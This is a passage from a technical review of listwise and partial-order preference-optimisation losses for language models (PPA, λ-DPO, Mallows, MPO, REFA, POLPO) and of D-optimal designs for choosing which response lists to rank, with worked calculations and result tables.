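The largest gap in the Mistral table is between single-pair training and everything else, but the single-pair run saw only two responses per prompt, while the other runs saw eight. It took about three and a half hours, compared with 11.7 to 12.9 hours for the others on the same hardware. Zhao and colleagues did not give single-pair training the same compute, for instance by adding prompts or pairs. The gap therefore shows what training on four times as many responses can do, but it is weak evidence for choosing between a pairwise and a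 listwise loss.

The differences among the losses that used all eight responses are small enough for run-to-run variation to matter. With a list of two, the full-ranking and all-pairs losses are the same function, yet their win rates on Qwen2-0.5B under the preference model were 60.1% and 60.8%. That gap is larger than PPA's lead over the all-pairs loss with lists of eight.

The supplementary Mistral results include a method called RankNet but do not give its formula. The name normally refers to the logistic all-pairs loss, and Liu and colleagues also use it that way. RankNet scored 86.9% on AlpacaEval, four points more than the row labelled all pairs, and it beat PPA according to both the preference model and ArmoRM. If the RankNet and all-pairs rows use the same loss, something else in the set-up can shift the results by as much as the choice of loss does.

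Tuning matters even more. On Mistral-7B, the win rate of the all-pairs loss under the preference model was 72.7% with β = 0.01, 85.3% with β = 0.05 and 79.2% with β = 0.1. If Zhao and colleagues had tested only β = 0.1, PPA would have appeared four points better than all pairs. They searched over β for the main losses, which makes the comparison much fairer, but they used one learning rate for all of them and also tuned PPA's temperature.

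Performance tended to fall when Zhao and colleagues tuned that temperature to make the smooth metric follow the true NDCG more closely, which raises a doubt about the theory behind PPA. They attribute the fall partly to flat regions with no gradient and partly to lists with several good responses, for which a strict order may be harmful. Replacing the exponential gain with the plain label made little difference, while removing the Sinkhorn scaling lowered performance by seven points. PPA's results are therefore weak evidence that NDCG itself is the right target. They are equally consistent with the simpler account from the first training step, that it helps to raise each response according to how far its score exceeds the list's average.

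The judges in both studies resemble the labellers. ArmoRM both labelled Zhao and colleagues' training data and judged the results. The other preference model they used as a judge comes from ArmoRM's developers and also builds on Llama 3 8B, so it may well score responses similarly. GPT-4 Turbo is more independent, but its judgements are sensitive to length. The human evaluations avoid these problems. Raters clearly preferred LiPO-λ in one study and only slightly preferred PPA in the other.

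### Mixed preference dimensions and images

A single order can hide disagreement between criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces λ-DPO, which keeps a separate target distribution over the responses for each criterion and mixes these distributions using weights λ that sum to one. This λ is unrelated to the one in LiPO-λ.

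The loss is the cross-entropy between the mixed target $p_k$ and the model's probability $P_k$ of choosing response $k$ first, so the push on response $k$ is $p_k - P_k$. Apart from the target, this is the softmax loss in Liu and colleagues' comparison. It uses information about every response but is not a likelihood of the whole order. Unlike losses that use only the order, it has a finite stopping point, because the push is zero when the model's probabilities match the target.

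Sun and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback and measured accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Average accuracy rose from 43.7% with DPO to 46.2% on Llama 3.2-1B, from 36.8% to 40.0% on Qwen 1.8B, from 58.4% to 63.3% on Llama 3-8B, and from 60.5% to 61.5% on Qwen2-7B. On Llama 3.2-1B, training on one criterion at a time gave between 45.5% and 45.8%, so most of the improvement over DPO there came without mixing criteria. Sun and colleagues did not test an all-pairs or full-ranking loss, so that improvement could come from either their loss or the extra responses. They also did not report win rates, so the results do not show whether people would prefer the models' answers.

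Bai, Yu and colleagues (2026) also apply the full-ranking loss to image generation in *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models*. Their method, Diffusion-LPO, combines user feedback on the images for a caption into one ranked list and applies the Plackett–Luce version of DPO. In tests on generating images from text, editing images and adapting to individual users' tastes, they report consistently better visual quality and agreement with preferences than pairwise DPO. Because the baselines are pairwise, the result supports using ranked lists of images but does not show which whole-order loss suits them best.

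### Lists sampled during training

All the language-model experiments above use a fixed set of responses. As training changes the model, those responses become less typical of its output. Liu and colleagues suggest sampling each list from the model being trained instead, which makes the method *on-policy*.

The first-step calculation shows what such a method would do. If a developer samples a new list for every update and resets the reference model to the current one each time, every update is a first step. It then has the same form as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to one prompt and pushes each by

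$$\frac{r_k - \bar r}{\text{standard deviation of } r_1, \dots, r_K},$$

where $r_k$ is its reward and $\bar r$ the group average. The all-pairs loss gives the same update, up to a constant, as GRPO with each reward replaced by the number of responses beaten. On average, this raises the chance that a new response beats another one from the same model. PPA, and LiPO-λ with random ties, push by gain minus average gain, which is GRPO's numerator with the gain as the reward.

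The full-ranking loss would penalise failures more heavily. In a long list, its push on a response is roughly $1 + \ln q$, where $q$ is the share of responses that are worse. The push is close to 1 for the best response, 0.31 for one in the middle of the list and −1.3 for one that beats only a tenth of the list.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also removes the main advantage that Liu and colleagues claim for using labels. Their two example lists, one with widely spaced labels and one with nearly equal labels, give the same pushes after this division. A developer who wants nearly equal responses to have less influence has to leave the division out.

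## Loss functions that use only part of the order

Developers sometimes have good reason not to train on a complete ranking. An annotator who can easily name the best of eight responses may be nearly guessing when ordering the fourth, fifth and sixth. Some interfaces let annotators mark only the best response or the best few. Automatic scores may separate good responses from bad ones reliably but order the good ones poorly. Software tests may show that one program is better than another but not how either compares with a third.

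The Plackett–Luce model treats all these cases in the same way. An incomplete answer excludes some full rankings and leaves others possible, so its probability is the total probability of the rankings that remain. If $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of comparisons and $\mathrm{LE}(\mathcal{R})$ is the set of full rankings that agree with all of them, the loss is

$$-\log \sum_{\tau \in \mathrm{LE}(\mathcal{R})} P(\tau \mid x).$$

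A set of comparisons that leaves some pairs undecided is a *partial order*. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces POLPO, which puts DPO's implicit rewards into an existing likelihood for partial orders.

Suppose an annotator places A above both B and C but does not compare B with C. Two rankings fit, A, B, C and A, C, B, and their probabilities sum to

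$$\tfrac{4}{7}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{4}{7}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{4}{7}.$$

This is the probability that A comes first. The loss is 0.560 and does not depend on the order of B and C. Treating the answer as two independent pairs would give a probability of 2/3 × 4/5, or 0.533, which is too low because the annotator's error on A affects both comparisons.

If the annotator reports only that A is above C, three rankings are consistent with the report. Their probabilities sum to 0.8, which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability that A beats C, and B's reward does not affect it. Leaving B out therefore differs from declaring a tie, which would push the model to give B the same reward as another response.

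As with dropped ties, the summed likelihood is correct only if the choice of which pairs to leave undecided does not depend on how the ranking turned out.

### One preferred response against several rejected ones

The worked example extends to a list of any length. If the annotator names only the best response, $w$, the loss is the first term of the full-ranking loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{top}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}.$$

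Let $P_j$ be the model's probability of choosing response $j$ first. The push is $1 - P_w$ on the preferred response $w$ and $-P_j$ on each rejected response $j$. If A, B and C have worths 4, 2 and 1 and A is preferred, the pushes are 0.43, −0.29 and −0.14. The loss pushes B down twice as strongly as C because the model currently rates B twice as high. This kind of feedback reveals little about how the rejected responses compare, as the information calculation showed.

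Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, describe two multi-negative versions of DPO from research on recommender systems. Both allow only one preferred item at a time, although users of such systems typically like several. S-DPO uses the loss above. DMPO instead compares the preferred response with the average implicit reward of the rejected ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(s_w - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne w} s_j\Big).$$

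The DMPO loss pushes every rejected response down equally, and it can be small even when a rejected response scores above the preferred one. Suppose the preferred response has an implicit reward of 0 and the two rejected ones have 1 and −9. The rejected rewards average −4, so the DMPO loss is only 0.018, while the top-choice loss is 1.313.

### Top-k feedback and the Mallows model

An annotator can also rank the best $k$ responses and leave the others unordered. The likelihood again simplifies, because every unordered response is below every ranked one:

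$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{top-}k} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{s_j}}.$$

Setting $k = 1$ in the top-$k$ loss gives the top-choice loss, and setting $k = K-1$ gives the full-ranking loss. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) includes the top-$k$ loss in a framework called Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, which works with any choice model that depends only on the responses' rewards and has a tractable likelihood.

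Their other example is a Mallows model, in which probability depends on distance between rankings and not on worth. The model has a central ranking and a dispersion parameter $\phi$ between 0 and 1. The probability of a ranking is proportional to $\phi$ raised to its distance from the central one. Most distances lead to sums over all permutations, but Tang and Feng use one, the reverse major index, that gives a simple formula. The probability that an annotator picks response $i$ from a set $S$ is

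$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{\phi^{d_i}}{1 + \phi + \dots + \phi^{|S|-1}},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of responses in $S$ that the central ranking places above $i$.

With $\phi = 1/2$ and the central ranking A, B, C, the probabilities of being picked first are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, as in the running example. If B is removed, A still beats C with odds of 4 to 1 under Plackett–Luce, but under this Mallows model C is now second of two, so the odds fall to 2 to 1. The Mallows model gives the same odds for any two responses compared on their own, however far apart they are in quality.

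The resulting loss counts ordering mistakes. For the best two of five responses it is

$$-\log\phi(x)\,\Big[4\,\sigma(s_2 - s_1) + \sigma(s_3 - s_2) + \sigma(s_4 - s_2) + \sigma(s_5 - s_2)\Big].$$

Tang and Feng use the logistic function in place of a strict count, which would have no useful gradient. They estimate $\phi(x)$ from the entropy of the language model's next-token predictions, so prompts on which the model is more certain get more weight.

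Unlike DPO, the Mallows loss concentrates on close comparisons and has little effect on those that the model gets badly wrong. If the model scores the worse of two responses 4 units higher, DPO's push on the pair is 0.98, close to its maximum. The push from one logistic term in the Mallows loss is only 0.018, compared with 0.25 when the two rewards are equal. This may protect training from mislabelled data, but it would also make real, large mistakes slow to correct.

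Tang and Feng used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to sample five responses to each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked the responses with a reward model, and kept different parts of each ranking. The table gives percentage win rates, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. AlpacaEval 2 also has a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' preference for longer answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback test |
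|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best–worst pair | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 62.4 |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| Plackett–Luce, top one | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
| Plackett–Luce, top two | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 64.0 |
| Mallows, best–worst pair | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 66.3 |
| Mallows, top one | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 | 67.6 |
| Mallows, top two | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 68.9 |

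Mallows with the top two beat DPO by nearly 13 points on the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate, but by less than one point after the length adjustment. SimPO, a pairwise method that divides log-probability by response length, had a higher length-adjusted win rate than either, at 44.2%. The choice of judge also matters. When GPT-5-mini judged Arena-Hard, Mallows with the top two scored 25.8% and DPO scored 25.9%.

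Adding the second rank helped under the Mallows model but not under Plackett–Luce, where three of the four scores fell slightly. Switching from Plackett–Luce to Mallows also made a large difference on its own. On three of the four scores, Mallows trained on only the best–worst pair beat Plackett–Luce trained on the top two.

Tang and Feng also varied $k$ for the Mallows loss. The raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates for $k$ from one to four were 51.2%, 53.0%, 52.6% and 51.1%, where $k = 4$ is the complete ranking. They suggest that the lower ranks are harder to judge and add noise. The win rates fit that explanation, but each has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and on Arena-Hard the best value was $k = 3$. A reward model produced all the rankings, so the experiment does not test whether people find the middle ranks difficult.

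The poor result for all pairs contrasts with Zhao and colleagues' experiments, where using all pairs clearly beat using a single pair. Tang and Feng's version took 11.5 hours to train, while the top-two losses took 3.5 hours on the same comparisons. Training on each pair as a separate example processes the same responses repeatedly, so overtraining may explain the result better than any flaw in the all-pairs likelihood. Dropping the lower ranks did not shorten training, because computing each of these losses still requires the reward of every response in the list.

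### A chosen set against a rejected set

When scores only separate good responses from bad ones, the natural partial order places every chosen response above every rejected one. The rejected responses' order sums out, as it did in the top-choice case, but the chosen responses' order does not. For $m$ chosen responses with worths $w_1, \dots, w_m$ and rejected responses with total worth $B$, the exact probability is

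$$\sum_{\rho}\prod_{t=1}^{m}\frac{w_{\rho(t)}}{B + \sum_{j=t}^{m} w_{\rho(j)}},$$

where $\rho$ runs over all $m!$ orders of the chosen responses. That is 24 terms for four chosen responses and 3.6 million for ten. If the annotator chooses A and B and rejects C, the probability is 0.381 + 0.229, or 0.610.

Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO), which Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, propose, uses a simpler expression:

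$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = -\log\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the annotator's *first* choice falls in the chosen set, which is 6/7 in the example. Requiring the first choice to be in the chosen set is weaker than requiring the partial order, because the ranking A, C, B meets the first requirement even though it places C above B.

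Mult-DPO approximates the exact probability from below. Imagine drawing $m$ responses independently, with replacement, in proportion to worth. The approximation is the probability of drawing each chosen response exactly once:

$$m!\prod_{i \in \text{chosen}}\frac{w_i}{W},$$

where $W$ is the total worth of the list. For A and B this gives 2 × 4/7 × 2/7, or 0.327. Zhu, Steck and colleagues prove that the exact probability is never smaller than this and exceeds it by a factor of at most $(1 + A/B)^{m-1}$, where $A$ is the total worth of the chosen responses. The approximation is therefore tightest when the rejected responses are strong, and it can loosen as training succeeds and the worth of the rejected responses shrinks. It can never exceed $m!/m^m$, which is 0.5 for two chosen responses and 0.094 for four. It reaches this maximum only when all the chosen responses have equal worth, so the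 loss tends to impose a tie that the annotator never reported.

The table compares these losses when A and B are chosen and C is rejected. The pushes are calculated at the true worths. The last two columns show the odds a model would learn with each loss from 105 Plackett–Luce annotators who each choose the best two of the three responses. Of these annotators, 64 reject C, 30 reject B and 11 reject A. The true odds are 2 to 1 in both columns. These calculations are original to this report.

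| Loss | Probability of the answer | Pushes on A, B, C | Learned odds, A over B | Learned odds, B over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact partial order | 0.610 | 0.13, 0.30, −0.43 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Each chosen–rejected pair | 0.533 | 0.20, 0.33, −0.53 | 2.73 | 2.13 |
| Mult-DPO | 0.327 | −0.14, 0.43, −0.29 | 1.25 | 1.83 |
| MPO | 0.857 | 0.10, 0.05, −0.14 | 2.73 | Unlimited |

Mult-DPO pushes A down even though A is the best response and the annotator chose it, and the gaps it learns are too small. MPO makes the opposite error and drives C's worth towards zero, although 41 of the 105 annotators put C in the chosen set. All four losses still learn the correct order. As with best–worst pairs, the odds have this meaning only if the annotations are noisy.

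When responses have scores, Gupta and colleagues put a response in the chosen set if its score $S_i$ is above the list's mean $\bar S$. Their weighted version adds $\alpha|S_i - \bar S|$ to each response's implicit reward, so responses far from the mean have more influence. With scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the pushes on the four responses at the first training step are 0.27, 0.23, −0.23 and −0.27, compared with 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.25 without weighting.

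An appendix gives a different formula, with $S_i - \bar S$ instead of $|S_i - \bar S|$. The pushes then become 0.22, 0.18, −0.22 and −0.18, so the worst response gets a weaker push than the mediocre one, contrary to the method's stated purpose. The printed code uses the absolute value, but it also divides the scores by $\alpha$ and multiplies the weighting term by $\beta$. The paper recommends both $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 10$, in different places. With $\beta = 0.01$, a score three points from the mean would multiply a response's weight by 1.35 at the first value and by 1.003 at the second.

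The most controlled experiment used UltraFeedback's four existing responses per prompt, which GPT-4 had scored. The table gives percentage win rates for two base models after supervised fine-tuning.

| Loss | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.6 | 12.7 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
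| InfoNCA | 14.8 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 14.8 |
| Best response against the rest | 15.2 | 10.1 | 17.3 | 15.9 |
| MPO | 18.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Weighted MPO | 20.3 | 12.8 | 20.1 | 18.5 |

MPO gains one to two points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2, and the weighting adds about two more. The Arena-Hard scores are almost the same as DPO's. Gupta and colleagues describe full-ranking and all-pairs baselines but leave both out of their main results, so the comparison does not show that splitting a list into two sets is better than using its order.

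In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from instruction-tuned models, scored them with a reward model, and contrasted the best two with the worst two. The length-controlled win rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 49.0% for MPO, 52.1% for weighted MPO and 40.3% for DPO. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, it was 28.2% for MPO and 26.8% for DPO, a difference of about one standard error. They copied the DPO figures from the paper that introduced SimPO, so the large gap on Llama may partly reflect different training data or a different reward model.

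### Matching a target distribution or contrasting sets

InfoNCA uses the scores themselves instead of dividing the list in two. It converts the scores into a target distribution over the responses and minimises the cross-entropy between this target and the model's first-choice probabilities $P_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log P_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{S_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_j/\tau}}.$$

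The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the target distribution concentrates on high-scoring responses. The push on each response is $p_i - P_i$, as in λ-DPO, so the list stops changing the model when the two distributions match.

Gupta and colleagues object to this stopping point. A poor response has a positive target probability, so once the model has lowered the response's probability far enough, lowering it further raises the loss. Under MPO, the loss keeps falling as the rejected responses' probabilities approach zero. They repeat the argument for a later method, REFA.

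$P_i$, the retained probability in this objection, is a response's share of the list based on implicit rewards, not the probability that the model will write it. If the scores are the true rewards of A, B and C and $\tau$ is 1, the target is 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Matching this target gives exactly the best policy for DPO's penalised objective. As calculated earlier, that policy can make A about a million times as probable as C when β is 0.1. An objection to stopping at this target is therefore an objection to the penalty, or to the choice of β and $\tau$.

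MPO has no comparable stopping point. Its loss treats a response just below the mean like a terrible one, and only the end of training limits how far the response's probability falls. For scores of 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 8.7, MPO's initial pushes are 0.25 on the top two responses and −0.25 on the other two. With $\tau = 1$, InfoNCA's are 0.04, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.04. InfoNCA therefore pushes less when scores are nearly equal. But it depends more on the scale of the scores, and Gupta and colleagues reasonably point out that reward models are often poorly calibrated.

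MPO beat InfoNCA in the table above. But the loss that contrasts the best response with the rest also drives the probability of rejected responses towards zero, and it beat InfoNCA by only 0.4 and 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. Removing probability from poor responses therefore explains little of MPO's lead. Keeping several good responses in the chosen set seems to matter more, which is plausible because the best-against-the-rest loss pushes down even the second-best response. Liu and colleagues' softmax loss, which has the same form as InfoNCA, also did badly against pairwise losses.

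Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, remove the reference model from the set contrast. Each response's score is β times its average log-probability per token, and a constant γ adjusts the weight of the rejected set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REFA}} = -\log\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} e^{s_i} + \gamma\sum_{j \in \text{rejected}} e^{s_j}}.$$

Averaging over tokens removes the automatic penalty on long responses but may create a different shortcut. Models tend to be more confident per token in longer texts, so a model might lower a rejected response's score by learning to end such responses early instead of learning what is wrong with them. This is a conjecture, supported by a plot of confidence against length for two models. REFA's remedy is to penalise the probability of ending a response in proportion to how much shorter the response is than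 the longest in the list.

With repeated rounds of sampling and training, REFA reached a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 60.3% and a length-controlled rate of 52.2% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After three rounds on the same model, MPO reached 57.7% and 53.8%. REFA's higher raw rate may therefore be partly due to longer answers.

### The claim that bias falls as 1/√n

Gupta and colleagues claim that using $n$ preferred responses per prompt reduces "alignment bias" in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. They define this bias for a measurable attribute of a response, such as its length. It is the distance between the attribute's average under the trained model, $\mu_\theta$, and its average over all acceptable responses, $\mu_{\mathcal{A}}$. The theorem states that

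$$\mathbb{E}\,|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\mathcal{A}}| \le \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest standard deviation of the attribute among acceptable responses to any prompt. If acceptable answers vary in length with a standard deviation of 100 words, the bound is 100 words for one preferred response and 50 for four.

The proof assumes that the preferred responses are independent draws from the acceptable ones and that the model can represent the true distribution. It then sets the trained model's average equal to the average of the $n$ preferred responses. The remaining error is the standard error of a sample mean.

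The MPO loss does not justify that step, because it depends only on the total share of the chosen set. A model can reach the same value by spreading probability over all the chosen responses or by concentrating it on one. If it concentrates on one, the other $n-1$ responses do nothing to reduce the bias. The proof also doesn't use the rejected responses, so it would suit a method that imitates the preferred responses much better than one that contrasts them with others.

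The definition also averages over prompts before measuring the distance, which lets independent errors cancel. With one preferred response for each of 64,000 prompts, the standard error in the example above would be 100/√64,000, or about 0.4 words. The theorem therefore gives no reason to collect more responses per prompt rather than more prompts.

The theorem also does not cover systematic errors in choosing the preferred responses. If acceptable answers average 200 words but a reward model prefers long ones, so that the chosen answers average 260, adding more responses brings the sample average closer to 260. The top two of five samples are also not independent draws from the acceptable responses. The theorem does not model annotators, so it cannot show whether people's judgements stay equally reliable when they have more to read. Gupta and colleagues found that MPO's results improved as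 the number of responses rose from two to eight, but many mechanisms besides the one in the theorem could produce that trend.

### Partial orders from several tests

POLPO applies the exact partial-order likelihood to tasks with several automatic checks. One response ranks above another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more, which is called *Pareto dominance*. Suppose three programs have the results (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) on three tests, where 1 is a pass. The first program dominates the third, but the second is not comparable with either. A reward based on the number of passes would also rank the first program above the second, and a reward given only for passing every test would score all three equally.

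Yamashita and colleagues compute the likelihood exactly without listing every ranking. Let $F(R)$ be the probability that the responses in a set $R$ finish in an order that agrees with the comparisons. Then

$$F(R) = \sum_{i \in \mathrm{top}(R)} \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in R} e^{s_j}}\,F(R \setminus \{i\}),$$

where $\mathrm{top}(R)$ contains the responses that nothing else in $R$ dominates, and the empty set has probability 1. For eight responses this requires at most 256 subsets instead of 40,320 orders. In the coding experiments, using this loss instead of GRPO's added less than 0.1% to training time. Mult-DPO's approximation is useful for recommender systems with many liked items, but lists of language-model responses are usually short enough for the exact calculation.

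In the first experiment, a very small policy filled in a three-branch version of FizzBuzz, a standard programming exercise in which the program must print different words for multiples of two given numbers and for multiples of both. Each program was tested on 60 inputs. For the usual pair, 3 and 5, only two of about 5.5 million possible programs were correct. Yamashita and colleagues measured how many sampled programs each method needed before the policy wrote a correct one with probability 0.9, with five runs for each of three pairs of numbers.

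POLPO succeeded in every run, after 96,000 to 100,000 programs on average. GRPO with a reward only for passing every input never succeeded within 512,000 programs. GRPO with the pass rate as its reward succeeded in three, three and one of the five runs. With the pair 3 and 11, it reached an average pass rate of 98% after 153,600 programs, but its programs almost never passed on the input 33, the only multiple of both. That input contributes only 1/60 of the reward, so a program that passes on 33 but fails on two other inputs gets a lower reward than one that fails only on 33, while POLPO leaves the two unordered.

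Yamashita and colleagues also separated the effect of the partial order from that of the loss by keeping POLPO's likelihood but ranking programs by pass rate. Learning was slower for two of the pairs and failed in two of the five runs for the third. In language-model experiments with eight responses per prompt, they report that POLPO improved complete correctness over scalar-reward training on two coding benchmarks, MBPP and APPS. The MBPP results are averages of three runs, while the APPS results come from one.

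Pareto dominance becomes rarer as the number of checks grows. If two responses each have a 50% chance of passing each of ten independent checks, one dominates the other only about 11% of the time. Real tests are usually correlated, which makes dominance more common. When no response in a list dominates another, the POLPO loss is zero and the model learns nothing from that list.

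## Choosing which responses to rank or keep

A list of nearly identical responses wastes an annotator's time whatever the loss function. Developers can avoid some of this waste by choosing responses carefully at two stages. Before annotation, they must decide without labels which lists are worth paying annotators to rank. After annotation, they often have more scored responses than they can practically train on and must decide which to keep. A selection rule that works well at one stage can work poorly at the other.

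### D-optimal design

Statisticians call the first problem experimental design. The usual approach in preference learning is *D-optimal design*, which divides the budget to maximise the determinant of the Fisher information. It assumes the linear reward model introduced earlier, with $d$ features.

A ranking gives information only about differences, so the calculation starts with the difference in features between two responses, $z_{jk} = \phi_j - \phi_k$. For list $i$, the developer adds up

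$$M_i = \sum_{j<k} z_{jk}\, z_{jk}^{\top}.$$

This matrix records how much the responses differ and in which directions. If the responses are equally good, it is proportional to the Fisher information in one ranking of the list. Otherwise the exact information also depends on how predictable each comparison is, and so on the unknown weights. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, replace the part that depends on the weights with a constant lower bound, which lets them compute the design before collecting any labels.

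A design gives each list a share $\pi_i$ of the rankings, and its information matrix is $V = \sum_i \pi_i M_i$. After $n$ rankings, the plausible weights fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det(nV)}$, so a larger determinant means less uncertainty about the weights overall. The developer also wants accurate predictions for every list. Summed over the pairs in list $i$, the variance of the estimated reward gaps is roughly proportional to $g_i/n$, where

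$$g_i = \sum_{j<k} z_{jk}^{\top} V^{-1} z_{jk}.$$

Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960, for single feature vectors, that the design with the largest determinant also has the smallest worst-case variance. Mukherjee and colleagues extend the theorem to lists. At the best design, the largest $g_i$ equals $d$.

The proof uses the fact that the average of the $g_i$, weighted by the budget shares, is always $d$. Moving budget towards list $i$ raises $\log\det V$ whenever $g_i$ is above this average, so at the maximum no $g_i$ exceeds $d$. No other design can have a worst value below $d$, because the largest $g_i$ is never below the average.

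Suppose the first feature of a response is its number of worked examples, and the second is 1 if the response cites a source. There are three candidate lists.

| List | Features of its three responses | $M_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) | $\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ |
| 2 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) | $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ |
| 3 | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) | $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ |

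In list 3, for example, the three differences are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), up to sign. Their squared entries sum to 2 for each feature, and the products of their two entries sum to 1. The next table compares three ways of dividing the budget.

| Shares of lists 1, 2 and 3 | $\det V$ | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $g_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3.44 | 2.32 | 1.55 | 2.13 |
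| 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.00 |

The last row is the D-optimal design, since its largest $g_i$ equals 2, the number of features. It assigns no rankings to list 2, in which two responses have identical features, because list 3 has as much variation in the second feature and some in the first. Dividing the rankings equally among the lists would take 16% more of them to bring the worst list to the same precision, so the gain here is modest.

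With $d$ features, an optimal design never needs more than $d(d+1)/2$ lists, however many are available. For 100 features that is 5,050 lists, so a developer with 100,000 prompts could leave most of them unlabelled. If the reward is not linear in the features, the model may be wrong on the unlabelled lists, and the design would not reveal the error.

### Choosing among given lists

Mukherjee and colleagues' method, Dope (D-optimal preference elicitation), applies this design to a fixed collection of lists. It draws lists according to their shares, collects one ranking for each draw, fits the weights with the full-ranking loss, and sorts the responses in every list by estimated reward. Its error measure is the total number of wrongly ordered pairs across all lists.

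Random sampling does badly when information is concentrated in a few lists. If only one list in a thousand contains responses that differ in some feature, random sampling selects that list about once in every thousand rankings, and the error bound grows with the number of lists. With the optimal design, the bound depends on the number of features instead.

The bound on wrongly ordered pairs falls exponentially with the number of rankings $n$. For a pair with reward gap $\Delta$, the exponent contains $-\Delta^2 n/(CK^4d)$, where $C$ is a constant, so halving the gap requires about four times as many rankings for the same bound. The factor $K^4$ comes from Zhu and colleagues' bound, which is probably loose in $K$.

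Mukherjee and colleagues compared Dope with random sampling, clustering, a design based on each list's average features, and APO, an earlier method that repeatedly collects feedback on the pair with the widest uncertainty. The table shows how many rankings the closest competing method needed to reach its lowest error, and how many Dope needed to match that error.

| Data | Lists and responses | Features | Closest rival | Dope |
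|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 400 lists of 4 | 36 | 100 | 60 |
| Nectar | 2,000 lists of 5 | 100 | 500 | 150 |
| Anthropic | 2,000 lists of 2 | 36 | 1,000 | 300 |

The savings are large, but the tests used only simulated rankings. For the two real datasets, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a linear reward to the existing preferences and then generated new rankings from it with Plackett–Luce. This guaranteed that the linear model was correct, which is the case where D-optimal design should do best. They left training reward models for language models to future work.

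They also considered an adaptive version, which updates the design as labels arrive. It was harder to implement, and they saw no benefit from it with pairs.

### Choosing K responses from a larger pool

A developer who samples 100 responses to a prompt has to form lists from them as well as choose which ones to have ranked. There are 4,950 possible pairs, 161,700 lists of three and about 17 trillion lists of ten. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) look for a D-optimal design over all these lists without writing them out.

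The starting point is the Frank–Wolfe method, which improves a design one list at a time. At each step it finds the list with the largest $g_i$ and moves budget to it, choosing the amount that raises the determinant most. With equal shares in the example above, list 1 has the largest value (2.32), so the first step moves 12% of the budget to it. List 3 then has the largest value, so the second step moves budget there.

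Finding the largest value normally means checking every list. DopeWolfe, the randomised version, checks only a random sample at each step, up to 100,000 lists in the largest experiments. It also computes $z^\top V^{-1} z$ once for each of the 4,950 pairs, then scores a list by adding the values for its pairs. Each step changes $V$ by a simple matrix, so the program can update the inverse instead of recomputing it.

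Thekumparampil and colleagues prove that the method converges, but the number of steps in their bound grows with the ratio of possible lists to sampled lists. For lists of ten from 100 responses, that ratio is about 170 million. The bound is large because they assume no progress at any step whose sample misses the best list, although a nearly best list usually helps almost as much as the best one. They report that the method converges in about 100 steps in practice. With lists of three, 1,000 steps took 27 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors.

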